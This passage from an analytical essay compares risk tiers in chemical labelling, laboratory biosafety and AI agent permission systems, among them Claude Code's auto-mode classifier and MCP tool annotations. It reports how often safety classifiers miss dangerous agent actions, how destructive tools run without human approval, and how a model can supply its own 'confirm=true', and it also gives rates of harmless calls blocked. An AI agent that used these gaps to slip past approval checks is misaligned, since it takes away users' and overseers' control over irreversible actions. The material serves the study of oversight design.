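Organisations have good reasons to keep choosing short scales despite these losses. According to the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, risk matrices are relatively easy to use and rank risks quickly. Britain's National Health Service wants a matrix that gives consistent results when people in different jobs use it. A nurse or a programmer can remember three tiers and apply them without looking anything up.

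But simplicity doesn't guarantee understanding. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people. Some saw flood risks on a matrix and others read a short text, and the matrix was not always better. One difficulty is that tier numbers usually go up in equal steps when the quantities behind them do not. In the British government's risk register, each likelihood category covers probabilities about five times those of the category below. Comprehension improved when Sutherland and colleagues labelled such categories 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The GHS categories have the same drawback, since their first four oral cut-offs rise by factors of between six and ten.

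Few tiers are also easier to maintain and check. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) says that in systems that approve agents' actions, categories that are too coarse cause safe actions to be blocked, while categories that are too fine make the classifier a burden to maintain. Finer categories also make audits harder. When a rule requires approval for every deletion, an auditor can search the logs for deletions that went ahead without it. If the rule depended on whether a call scored 0.61 or 0.63, the auditor would have to reconstruct the score.

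A designer rarely needs more tiers than there are distinct controls. If a system can only allow a call, ask the user or refuse, a fourth tier must share its control with one of the others. GHS categories 1 and 2 share a label, but the extra category is useful because transport rules treat them differently. A new control can also justify a new tier. If an automatic check costs 10 cents and prevents half of the harm, it is worth running on calls with an expected loss of $1 but not on those with an expected loss of 5 cents, so the designer has a reason to put them in separate tiers.

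Replacing tiers with a score doesn't necessarily produce finer decisions. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that gives an agent's plan a score of up to 1, based on its weakest step, and approves the plan if the score is at least 0.80. The 979 approved plans had only four distinct scores, because the scores came from a few underlying tiers. Raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.81 would not have rejected any of them. Raising it just above 0.81 would have rejected 105 plans, and no more would have failed until the cut-off passed 0.855, which would have rejected another 211.

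### Chemicals that change category between tests

Fewer tiers also mean fewer cut-offs for noisy measurements to cross. In *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies*, Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) collected rat LD50 results from several public databases and the European Chemicals Agency, and kept the 2,441 chemicals with at least two different results. Of these, 969 (40%) fell into more than one GHS category, including 33 that fell into three and two that fell into four. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's scheme, which has one fewer cut-off, 809 chemicals fell into more than one category.

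Each row of the next table covers the chemicals that at least one study had placed in the row's category, and gives the share of their results that fell into each category. Category 5 here includes everything above 2,000 mg/kg.

| Placed at least once in | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 | Category 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | **53.3%** | 34.9% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
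| Category 2 | 7.7% | **48.9%** | 33.2% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Category 3 | 0.2% | 7.1% | **61.9%** | 28.9% | 1.9% |
| Category 4 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 11.0% | **66.1%** | 21.8% |
| Category 5 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 23.8% | **75.0%** |

Karmaus and colleagues read the figures on the diagonal, which run from 49% to 75%, as the probability that a repeat test gives the same category. These figures are probably too high, because their formula also counts the result that put the chemical in the category, which always matches. The 53 chemicals ever placed in category 1 had about 195 results, of which 104 gave category 1. Removing one category 1 result per chemical leaves 51 out of 142, or 36%. The same correction gives about 31% for category 2 and 46% for category 3.

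Removing duplicate values has the opposite effect. When several databases listed the same value for a chemical, Karmaus and colleagues kept it only once, because they usually couldn't tell whether different laboratories had obtained it or one study had been copied. This avoided double counting, but it must also have removed some cases in which laboratories independently obtained the same value.

How much a disagreement between tests matters depends on the controls for each category. A substance that moves between categories 1 and 2 keeps the same label. But in the category 3 row, 31% of the results fell in categories 4 and 5, whose labels have no skull. Results for a few chemicals varied enormously. One test of iridium tetrachloride gave an LD50 of 4.67 mg/kg and another gave 1,560 mg/kg, so it could be in category 1 or category 4, depending on the test.

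Karmaus and colleagues looked for an explanation in the chemicals' structure, physical properties and uses, and found none. They attribute the variation to the animals and the way laboratories run the tests. Strain, sex and age can all affect the result. For example, the LD50 of the dioxin TCDD is 10 to 18 micrograms per kilogram in Long Evans rats and above 7,200 in Wistar Hannover rats. The databases rarely recorded such details, so Karmaus and colleagues could not separate their effects.

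Karmaus and colleagues used the typical spread to derive a margin of uncertainty of ±0.24 on a log10 scale, or a factor of about 1.74 in either direction. If a measured LD50 is 5 mg/kg, the true value could therefore be anywhere from 2.9 to 8.7 mg/kg, a range that includes parts of both category 1 and category 2.

For example, suppose a substance's true LD50 is 250 mg/kg, which puts it in category 3, just below the cut-off of 300. The study's median deviation was 0.0953 log10 units. If the errors are normally distributed, multiplying this by 1.48 gives a standard deviation of about 0.14. The cut-off is 0.079 log10 units, or 0.56 standard deviations, above the true value. About 29% of test results will therefore exceed it and give the substance the milder label, even if every laboratory follows the protocol.

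The real figure may be higher, because most of the chemicals had only two or three measured values, and the deviation from the middle of so few values understates the true spread. The study's root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 0.197. Using that as the standard deviation raises the share of wrong labels to 34%.

### Where auto mode sets its cut-off

Claude Code's designers had to decide how suspicious a call must look before auto mode blocks it, without a measure like the LD50 to compare with a limit. Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation shows the effect of two settings, the fast first stage deciding alone and the full two-stage pipeline that users get.

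| Measure | Test set | First stage alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous calls allowed | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous calls allowed | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage's reasoning helps it tell harmless calls from dangerous ones, so it does more than loosen the cut-off. But because it can only release blocked calls, it can't reduce the rate of missed dangers and may increase it.

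The 17% is also uncertain, because it represents only nine of 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The difference between the two settings is five or six actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to the action.

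Whether the second stage is worth having depends on how common dangerous calls are, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 calls, the first stage alone would block about 8,500 harmless ones and allow seven dangerous ones. The full pipeline would block 400 harmless ones and allow 17 dangerous ones. The second stage therefore prevents about 780 needless blocks for each additional dangerous call it lets through. If one call in 100 were dangerous, it would prevent only 77.

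Needless blocks add up, even though Anthropic says each one usually means only a single retry, and 780 retries may seem worthwhile to save a production database. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session. If 8.5% of harmless calls were blocked, a harmless session would reach that limit after about 235 classified calls, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. Anthropic built auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, and frequent interruptions might lead them to do that again. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

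Newer figures cover only the misses. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands in a comparison with human reviewers, a miss rate of 11%. The commands were designed to be clearly dangerous, so the result does not show that the classifier has improved on the earlier 17%. A test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provides better evidence of improvement. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

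Anthropic did not publish a new false-positive rate with these results, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from a better classifier and how much from a stricter one. Any classifier can miss fewer dangerous actions by blocking more actions overall. The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used deliberately ambiguous requests and found that the classifier allowed 70.3% of unsafe actions and blocked 31.9% of safe ones. The paper cautions against comparing this result with Anthropic's 17%.

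### What a safety margin costs

A regulator worried about the 29% of wrong labels could add a safety margin, giving a substance the milder category 4 label only if its measured LD50 exceeded 300 by the full margin of uncertainty. This would raise the effective cut-off to about 521. The next table shows the probability that a single test leads to a skull on the label, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.14.

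| True LD50 (mg/kg) | Correct category | Skull with a cut-off of 300 | Skull with a cut-off of 521 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3 | 71% | 99% |
| 400 | 4 | 19% | 79% |
| 700 | 4 | Under 1% | 18% |

The margin nearly eliminates the dangerous error for the first substance, but it also causes most tests of the second substance to give it a label it shouldn't have. The label of any substance with a true LD50 near 521 still depends on chance, but the mistakes there are on the cautious side.

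The data that Karmaus and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how a margin would affect labelling overall. Of the 3,095 results in category 4, 528 were between 300 and 500 mg/kg. Moving only those into category 3 would enlarge that category by 45%, from 1,166 results to 1,694. Many of the additional skull symbols would be on substances that don't meet the criteria for one, and warehouse workers would learn less from each symbol if they saw it everywhere.

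A margin is worth the needless reviews it adds when missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. In the earlier case of the 1,000 calls, a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm, so a margin would be worthwhile if it added fewer than ten needless reviews for each dangerous call it caught.

Fewer items are controlled more strictly than necessary if those inside the margin are checked again instead of automatically getting the stricter control. Auto mode's second stage works this way. A regulator could order further tests only for substances whose measured LD50 fell between 300 and 521. For the substance with a true LD50 of 250, averaging four tests on the log scale would reduce the chance of the wrong label only from 29% to 13%, and would require four times as many rats.

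Better measurement can reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving a cut-off cannot do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for coding agents. A standard command that only clears out old build files in one project may delete the source code in another, depending on a script that the command runs. Wu and colleagues created 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command destroys a file, and paired each with a safe version that has the same request and command but a harmless script. A model that judges only the text of the request and command has little chance of telling the two versions apart.

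They first showed the approving model the whole conversation instead of only the command. This cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 44.1% to 17.6%, but raised the share of safe twins that the model blocked from 52.0% to 61.8%. The model had become more cautious without becoming much better at telling the two apart. Asking a model to predict the command's effects cut the harm further, to 3.9%, and left the false blocks at 61.8%.

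The paper's own system, Caper, saves a copy before running each command in an isolated workspace, then shows the approving model what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the copy. Harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%. Caper added about half a second to each allowed command and raised the cost of running the models from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task.

Such a trial run works only for effects that software can undo. Caper can restore files, but it cannot recall a message or bring back data deleted from someone else's server, so Wu and colleagues switched off network access during the tests. They did not test it against an attacker who writes a script that is harmless during the trial and does its damage later. When an agent tries to delete a remote branch or email a supplier, a designer still has to judge the call before it takes effect and decide how much doubt is enough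 to stop it.

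## Misclassification when suppliers label their own products

An item ends up in the wrong tier if the information about it is wrong, even when the cut-off is well chosen. Most of that information comes from suppliers. Chemical companies classify most of their own substances, and developers annotate their own MCP tools. A severe label can reduce a supplier's sales, and some suppliers lack the data or the interest to choose the right label.

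### Who classifies a chemical

In the EU, the company that makes or imports a substance normally decides which hazard categories the substance belongs in, which is called self-classification. The company then notifies the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which publishes the results in an inventory. The EU's CLP regulation doesn't require any new tests, so the company works from whatever data it can find.

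Authorities set a binding ("harmonised") classification for a small minority of substances. *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification* (Kättström, Beronius and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Usually a national authority proposes a classification, a committee at ECHA gives an opinion, and the European Commission decides. The active ingredients of pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants and rat poison) must go through this procedure for every type of hazard. For other substances, it mainly covers cancer, genetic mutations, reproductive harm and allergies of the airways.

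ECHA's Classification and Labelling Inventory covers about 350,000 substances. In 2025 it held just over 4,400 harmonised classifications and about 7 million from companies, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *ECHA launches revamped Classification and Labelling Inventory* (2025).

Kättström and colleagues found 20 EU laws that impose duties based on a substance's CLP hazard class. Nineteen of them cover substances that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, and seven of those 19 ban some uses or exposures. Most of the duties apply whenever a substance meets the criteria for a hazard class, even if no authority has classified it. A company that classifies its solvent as carcinogenic may have to stop selling it for some purposes, while a competitor that overlooks the same evidence can keep selling the solvent until an inspector notices.

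### Different classifications and wrong ones

*Classification and Labelling Inventory* (Atlason, 2013), a presentation for ECHA, reported that companies had notified different classifications for about 25% of substances. At the time, ECHA had received 5.8 million notifications for 122,000 substances, an average of nearly 48 each.

Some of these differences are legitimate. If two companies sell the same solvent but one company's process leaves a carcinogenic impurity in it, the two products need different labels. Physical form can matter too, since a metal may catch fire easily as a fine powder but hardly at all as a solid bar. Other differences arise because companies have different data or interpret the same data differently. Atlason also said that plain errors were common, such as an incorrect hazard statement or a missing part of the label.

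A buyer who looks up the solvent can't tell which kind of difference it is. Companies report impurities to ECHA, but the public inventory leaves out each product's composition and the name of the company that notified it.

The true error rate could therefore be higher or lower than 25%. The 25% includes legitimate differences, which aren't errors, and leaves out mistakes that companies share. For example, if fifty companies copy the same wrong entry, the inventory shows them in agreement, so the mistake doesn't count toward the 25%.

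When the European Commission proposed a revision of CLP in 2022, it gave a much larger number, writing that almost 60% of companies had "multiple notified classifications for a single substance". The figure comes from ECHA's *A study to gather insights on the drivers, barriers, costs and benefits* (2017), for which the consultancy Amec Foster Wheeler surveyed chemical companies. In that survey, 59% of respondents said they had seen different classifications of the same substance in the inventory. This is the share of respondents who had noticed at least one such case, not the share of companies with conflicting entries of their own, and it doesn't measure how many substances have conflicting entries.

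The survey is compatible with an inventory that had become worse, stayed the same or improved since 2013, so the two figures don't show that the problem had more than doubled. A respondent's chance of finding a substance with differing entries depended on how many substances they looked up. If 25% of substances still had differing entries, a respondent who looked up just three at random would have had a 58% chance of finding at least one. A respondent who looked up 20 would have had about the same chance if only 4.4% of substances had differing entries.

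The respondents were also unusual. Amec Foster Wheeler emailed about 5,700 contacts, advertised the survey in ECHA's newsletter and received 322 responses. Of those who answered the relevant question, 74% had updated a registration, whereas 64% of all registrations submitted since 2008 had no updates. Companies interested in such paperwork were probably more likely to reply and to have noticed conflicting entries.

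The survey is more useful for its explanations of the differences. The most common main reason, given by 28% of the 87 people who named one, was disagreement over how to apply the criteria and which classification was correct. Others mentioned impurities, ignorance of changes in the criteria, and companies that submitted a classification without any data on the substance.

The Commission also cited inspections in which 75% of 2,752 products broke CLP's rules. ECHA's *REF-8 project report on enforcement of CLP, REACH and BPR duties* (2021) describes these inspections, which checked whether online advertisements told customers about a product's hazards, as CLP requires. Inspectors found no hazard information in 1,321 advertisements and missing or incomplete details in another 744. A drain cleaner with a perfect label on the bottle would fail if the web page didn't mention that it burns skin.

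The 75% probably overstates the problem across the whole market, because inspectors in many countries picked products they expected to be risky. ECHA reports that non-compliance for mixtures fell from 82% in an earlier project to 54%. However, the 54% leaves out the 1,321 advertisements with no hazard information, so the improvement may be much smaller, or there may have been none.

The inspectors also examined the label when an advertisement included a clear picture of it. Of 292 such labels, 33 (11%) lacked required information. This check looked only for missing elements, and a label can have every element and still show the wrong category. A 2018 project on the classification and labelling of mixtures came closer to measuring misclassification. It found faults in 1,398 of 3,391 products (41%), but this total also includes labelling faults.

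Inspectors have since made correct classification an explicit target. ChemistryViews reported that a project scheduled for 2025 would check the classification of mixtures sold online. According to HSA, Ireland's workplace safety regulator, another EU-wide project is checking hazardous mixtures during 2026. Until such projects publish their results, buyers can't use the familiar figures of 25%, 60% and 75% to judge how likely a given chemical is to be in the wrong category.

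### Making companies explain the differences

CLP already required companies that notify the same substance to "make every effort" to agree on one entry. In January 2013, ECHA opened an online discussion room for each substance, where companies could negotiate anonymously. Atlason expected the entries to converge over time.

The 2017 survey suggests why many companies didn't update their registrations. Most respondents (68%) had no system to alert them to new data that might affect their registrations. Many thought of registration as the end of the process, and in interviews they said updates cost more than they were worth. Some complained that inspectors in other countries were less strict, so competitors there had no reason to pay for the same work.

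The 2024 revision of CLP, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865*, adds a requirement that a company give ECHA a reason if its classification for a type of hazard is milder than the most severe one in the inventory, or if the company introduces a more severe one. After deciding to change a classification, a company has six months to update its entry.

The duty to give reasons should help ECHA tell legitimate differences from errors. The company with the purer solvent can point to the missing impurity, while one that copied an outdated entry will struggle to give a reason. But a company can satisfy the rule with a poor explanation, and two companies that sincerely disagree can both keep their entries.

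Later simplification appears not to have changed companies' duty to give ECHA these explanations. In November 2025 the EU postponed several parts of the revision to 1 January 2028. Packaging Gateway's *EU postpones chemical labelling rules* lists them as relabelling deadlines, label formats, advertising, online sales and labels on fuel pumps. The delay affects online advertisements, where inspectors had found so much information missing.

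A second package goes further on labels. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify rules for the chemicals sector* (2026) describes the package's changes to CLP as a simplification of labelling rules and doesn't mention the inventory. The deal was provisional in June 2026, and EU Chemicals Platform (2026) expected formal adoption later that year.

### Labels that developers give their own tools

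MCP has no equivalent of a harmonised classification, so no authority can overrule a developer's annotations or supply missing ones.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, measured how often developers leave out tool annotations. The official registry listed 24,135 servers in August 2026, including 7,258 that users install from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and run on their own machines. Afsar drew 400 of these 7,258 at random and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a password. Only 195 started properly. They offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations.

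Developers seem to decide whether to annotate tools for a whole server at a time. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and the other 122 had none. The sample is therefore closer to 194 decisions than to 2,766 decisions about individual tools. One server had 300 tools, so its developer's choice alone could change the share of unannotated tools by 11 percentage points. The share of servers without annotations is similar, at 63%.

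A hand-picked set of 24 well-known servers had given a lower rate of 41.5%, so the random draw matters. But the draw covers only part of the registry. Servers of this type made up 31% of it, and about half of all entries ran only on their developers' own machines, where Afsar's test couldn't reach them. The draw also leaves out servers that need a password, which may include many commercial services.

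A missing annotation is less dangerous than a wrong one, as long as the host follows MCP's pessimistic defaults and treats the unannotated tool as destructive. Afsar counted annotations without checking whether they were correct.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined what the tools actually do. They took the 200 most popular of 17,554 public code repositories from the registry, plus 800 chosen at random from the rest. A program searched the code for tools that might be destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. It flagged about 2,000, and the researchers selected 366 of them for closer study.

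Two language models from different companies then read each tool's code and independently classified whether the tool was destructive and what the server did before running it. A third model settled disagreements. The models classified 269 tools as destructive. Two people checked a sample of 60 and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation in 58 cases, though they had a somewhat narrower idea of what counts as destructive.

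| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Runs the tool at once; no annotation marks it as destructive | 70% |
| Runs the tool at once; an annotation marks it as destructive | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the language model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs the tool | 0.2% |
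| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

Taking the first two rows together, an estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation by the server (95% interval 82 to 95). The confirmation step in the third row adds little protection. A typical tool of this kind will not delete a file until the call includes "confirm=true", but the agent can repeat the call with that setting.

The 90% is more reliable than the split between its two parts. When Yao and colleagues listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found that their search program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. They corrected for this, but the correction is based on those 40 repositories, so the share in the first row could be anywhere between 43% and 88%. The combined figure stayed between 87% and 91% whichever of the 40 repositories they left out.

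### How each side leaves the check to the other

A server that doesn't request confirmation would do little harm if the host always requested it. Yao and colleagues therefore examined 41 popular open-source hosts with their default settings, including 25 finished applications and 16 software kits for building applications. An AI coding agent traced the path of an ordinary tool call through each host's code. A second agent independently repeated this for 20 of the hosts and got the same result each time.

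By default, 32 of the 41 hosts had no approval step, including 16 of the applications and all 16 kits. Seven asked the user before ordinary calls. Codex used the annotations to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code used a classifier. Marking a tool as destructive made no difference in the other 39 hosts, because they either asked anyway or never asked. Perfect annotations on every tool would therefore change little unless more hosts used them. Developers may see little point in writing annotations that so few hosts use.

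Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) obtained a similar result from a much larger sample in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. They used a language model to classify 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that 37.2% contain code that can block a tool call until someone approves it. Yao and colleagues used a stricter test, counting only applications that require this approval by default, and found 8 of 25 (32%).

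Each side has a plausible reason to leave the check to the other. The makers of software kits expect programmers to add approval steps that suit their applications, and 12 of the 16 kits provide a way to do so. Some server developers expect the host to ask. One server, which controls the mapping program QGIS, skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", according to its instructions. Some hosts do this, but most in the survey do not.

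Even a developer who wants to ask for the user's approval may be unable to, because an MCP server can ask only through the host, and many hosts don't relay such requests. One database server requests confirmation before deleting an entire database, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the request. By default, Cline, a popular coding assistant, neither relays the request nor shows one of its own, so the server would delete the database without anyone's approval.

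This pattern is common among the few servers that request confirmation at all. Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools that prompt the user for confirmation by default. If the host couldn't relay the prompt, 30 ran anyway, 100 accepted confirmation from the language model instead, and only 38 refused to run.

To estimate the combined effect, Yao and colleagues paired every destructive tool in their sample with every application. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without approval. Adding seven commercial products, including Claude Code and Cursor, reduced the figure to 47.5%. Both figures count an obscure application as much as one with millions of users and assume default settings, which users and companies can change, so the share of deletions that run without approval in practice could be much higher or lower.

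### A central authority

A registry could appoint reviewers to classify tools, as the EU does for some chemicals. Users would no longer depend on the supplier's honesty, and two companies selling the same product could not label it differently.

The main drawback of central classification is the labour it requires. The number of harmonised classifications is only a little over 1% of the number of substances in ECHA's inventory, although some entries cover a whole group of related substances. MCP tools would be even harder to keep up with. Afsar found that the registry grew by about 195 servers a day between July and August 2026. If new servers have as many tools as those in Afsar's sample, that is almost 2,800 tools a day. At five minutes per tool, classifying them would take 29 people working eight hours every day, not counting updates to existing servers.

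Language models could do much of this work, judging by how closely they matched the human reviewers in the survey. But they need to see the code, and when a server runs on its developer's own machines, a reviewer cannot confirm that it is running the published code.

An authority can also save effort by choosing which cases to review. ECHA decides which substances to examine first partly by how much the entries in its inventory disagree. A registry could similarly send a tool to a human reviewer only when an automatic classification is more severe than the developer's own. The remaining danger is that a wrong harmonised classification binds every supplier. When companies classify their own products, a competitor's correct entry may expose a mistake.

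### A strict default

Another option is to assume the worst about any unlabeled item, which requires no reviewers. MCP's rules already recommend this, but few hosts do it. CLP, by contrast, bases classification on existing information, so a substance that nobody has tested for cancer won't carry a cancer warning. A separate EU law, REACH, determines which tests companies must run.

Yao and colleagues calculated what several changes would do to their pairs of destructive tools and applications.

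| Change | Tool runs without approval | Server refuses because the host can't relay its question |
|---|---|---|
| None (current defaults) | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Every host relays servers' questions to the user | 56.7% | 0% |
| Every host asks unless an annotation marks the tool as read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered | 0% | 71.0% |

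Relaying questions helps little because so few servers send any. A strict default in the host closes most of the gap, but it causes many more prompts for harmless tools. It also gives developers a reason to add annotations, since a tool marked as read-only would run without interruption. But this also rewards developers who falsely mark dangerous tools as read-only, because those tools would run without interruption too.

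The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools with reassuring annotations. This is the closest either field comes to a measured rate of dangerous mislabelling, but some of those labels may be accurate. Yao and colleagues counted a tool that sends messages as destructive, while MCP's definition covers only tools that delete or overwrite. The figure also covers only tools that the search program flagged, and including the ones it missed raises the share to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

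Strict servers prevent unapproved actions but make most tools unusable in most applications. A server can't detect whether the host has already asked the user, so it would sometimes refuse an action the user had just approved. Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts should be able to declare that they obtain human approval, so that servers refuse only when nobody has been asked. Servers would then have to trust how hosts describe themselves, as hosts already have to do with servers.

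### Distrust of unknown suppliers

Hosmer proposes that hosts ignore annotations from untrusted servers, which would prevent much of the false reassurance. If hosts also used a strict default, they would ask about the remaining mislabelled tools too, unless those tools came from a trusted server.

ECHA's inspections offer some support for treating suppliers differently. Advertisements on online marketplaces, which host many separate sellers, broke the CLP rules in 92% of cases, compared with 71% in web shops that sell directly. Every product inspectors checked on marketplaces with no legal presence in the EU failed. But 71% is also very poor, so a buyer who trusted every shop with a known owner would still have missed most of the violations in this sample.

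This disadvantages honest newcomers. If the accounting firm from the earlier example correctly marks its invoice look-up as read-only, a host that doesn't know the firm will still interrupt the user at every look-up. The user can stop the interruptions by marking the whole server as trusted, but that also means accepting the annotations on its other tools, including any that are wrong. If hosts ignore a new developer's annotations, the developer has less reason to write them.

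Chemical buyers can check an unfamiliar supplier's classifications against those from other companies. In an interview for the 2017 study, one company said it compared classifications from its suppliers outside the EU with ECHA's inventory and asked the suppliers to correct discrepancies. This works because many companies classify the same substance. An MCP tool usually has only one developer and therefore only one label, so a host would need to compare that label with the results of an automatic code review.

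A host can accept warnings from anyone and require evidence only for labels that say a tool is safe, because a malicious developer gains by marking a dangerous tool as safe but gains little from the reverse. Codex partly does this by letting a destructive annotation override a read-only one. Under a strict default, believing an unnecessary warning changes nothing, because the host would have asked about the tool anyway.

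## Boundary disputes: does the tier belong to the thing or to its use?

Even when a tool is labelled honestly and carefully, two reviewers can agree on everything it does and still put it in different tiers, because one is classifying the tool and the other is classifying what people will do with it. Microbiologists have similarly argued over whether a pathogen is dangerous in itself or only during certain procedures. Chemists and lawyers spent nine years arguing over whether to classify a white pigment as a carcinogen when only its dust causes cancer.

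### The case for each side

A tier based on the thing requires one decision per item. A laboratory that uses 50 pathogens in 20 procedures can look up 50 risk groups, whereas classifying every use could take 1,000 assessments. The tier also stays the same when the item changes hands. A company that sells a solvent doesn't know whether the buyer will pour it in a ventilated cupboard or a closed bathroom, so it can only label the solvent's inherent hazards. An inspector can check that label against test data without watching anybody work.

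The drawback of assigning the tier to the thing is that one tier has to cover very different uses. A hospital that kills the bacteria in a sample before testing it faces much less danger than a research institute that grows the same bacteria by the litre. If both must build the same laboratory, either the hospital wastes money or the institute is unsafe.

Tiers based on use reflect the real risk more closely because they can account for the quantity, the procedure and the worker's skill. But somebody has to understand these factors, which can change between the assessment and the work. An inspector has to judge whether the assessment was reasonable, which is harder than checking a number against a list. And people who assess their own work have an incentive to rate its risk low, as suppliers do when they label their own products.

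The developer of an MCP tool that uploads files knows how the tool works, but not which files a user will upload or who will be able to read them. The developer can therefore supply a tier only for the tool. The host can better classify the use because it has access to the request and the arguments.

### How a risk group became a laboratory level

Earlier editions of the WHO's biosafety manual used both risk groups and biosafety levels, and readers came to treat the two as one scale. The foreword to the fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* calls this a "misconception", since risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff. In one of its examples, a vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to laboratory workers until they come into contact with the blood. WHO also cites a review of recent laboratory infections that attributed most of them to human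 factors, which a pathogen's risk group does not measure.

The third edition of the WHO *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2004) introduced risk assessment. But *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety*, a proposal written while the fourth edition was in preparation, described risk groups and biosafety levels as still the "de facto starting point" for planning a laboratory. The fourth edition, published on 21 December 2020, dropped both the groups and the levels, according to Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021).

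Laboratories that follow the new manual start by gathering information about the pathogen, the procedure, the building and the people. They judge how likely an exposure or release is and how serious it would be, decide whether that risk is acceptable, choose controls, and review them later. The controls come in three sets:

- Core requirements apply to all work with pathogens, and most clinical and diagnostic work needs nothing more.
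- Heightened control measures are for moderate to high risks. The laboratory picks the ones that address the particular danger, such as equipment that captures airborne droplets for a procedure that creates them.
- Maximum containment measures are for the rare work with very high risks, such as research on a globally eradicated pathogen.

The manual still has three tiers, but they apply to a piece of work instead of a pathogen. WHO rates the likelihood of exposure as very low for running a genetic test on an inactivated sputum sample, and low for preparing a live sample for the microscope. The example at the other end of its list is growing more than ten litres of a pathogen for a study in which animals inhale it.

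The *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2022), from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, matches the old BSL-2 and BSL-3 material to the new heightened measures, and the BSL-4 material to maximum containment. The manual therefore no longer has the line between BSL-2 and BSL-3, which used to determine whether a laboratory needed special ventilation. *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections* argues that staff could safely add small, dilute amounts of the scrub typhus bacterium to cell cultures inside a safety cabinet in a BSL-2 room, wearing the protective equipment for risk group 3 where warranted.

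This approach also has cut-offs. The manual illustrates the assessment with a three-by-three matrix of likelihood and consequence, the kind of grid that Cox criticised. Except where national law applies, each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, so two laboratories with identical facts could both follow the manual and choose different controls. WHO warns laboratories not to raise their tolerance instead of finding the money for controls, but the manual gives no fixed level that an outsider could hold them to.

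The manual also has limited force because it tells laboratories to consider national regulations first. Laboratories in countries whose laws tie risk groups to biosafety levels therefore have to keep using the levels.

### What laboratories with few experts lost

The old link between risk groups and biosafety levels was crude, but a technician in a district hospital could look up tuberculosis, find risk group 3 and know to ask for a BSL-3 laboratory. Under the new approach, someone has to consider how many bacteria it takes to infect a person, whether a centrifuge will spread them through the air, and how often the power fails.

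Even specialists often lack the data for such judgements. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, part of a project by WHO, the World Organisation for Animal Health and the think tank Chatham House, describes gaps in the evidence on laboratory safety and warns that policies aren't always clearly based on evidence. Laboratory staff who rely on an unsound procedure may wrongly believe they are safe.

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, laboratories had no official list to rely on. According to *Biosafety and biosecurity challenges during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond*, many poorer countries depend on richer ones to classify a new pathogen, because they can't afford the high-containment laboratories needed for that research. International bodies took up to six months to agree on universal recommendations for testing safely, so laboratories had to write their own protocols while knowing little about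 the virus. The fourth edition wasn't out yet, so it didn't cause this delay, but laboratories that follow it are expected to do a similar kind of assessment routinely.

Supporters of the change reply that the old rule also hurt poorer laboratories, because it called for buildings they couldn't afford. *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety* says that lower construction and operating costs should make laboratories easier to sustain. The road map adds that maintaining sophisticated equipment can itself increase risk, and that unnecessary precautions can distract or demotivate staff. A hospital may be better protected by a simple laboratory that its staff can run well than by one with a ventilation system that nobody nearby can repair.

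WHO kept some rules that don't require an expert. The core requirements apply whatever the assessment finds, and staff should treat a sample as infectious if they know little about it. A small laboratory can start with these rules, but it is harder to recognise when the core requirements are not enough. The risk group used to provide a rough answer to that question.

### National lists that disagree

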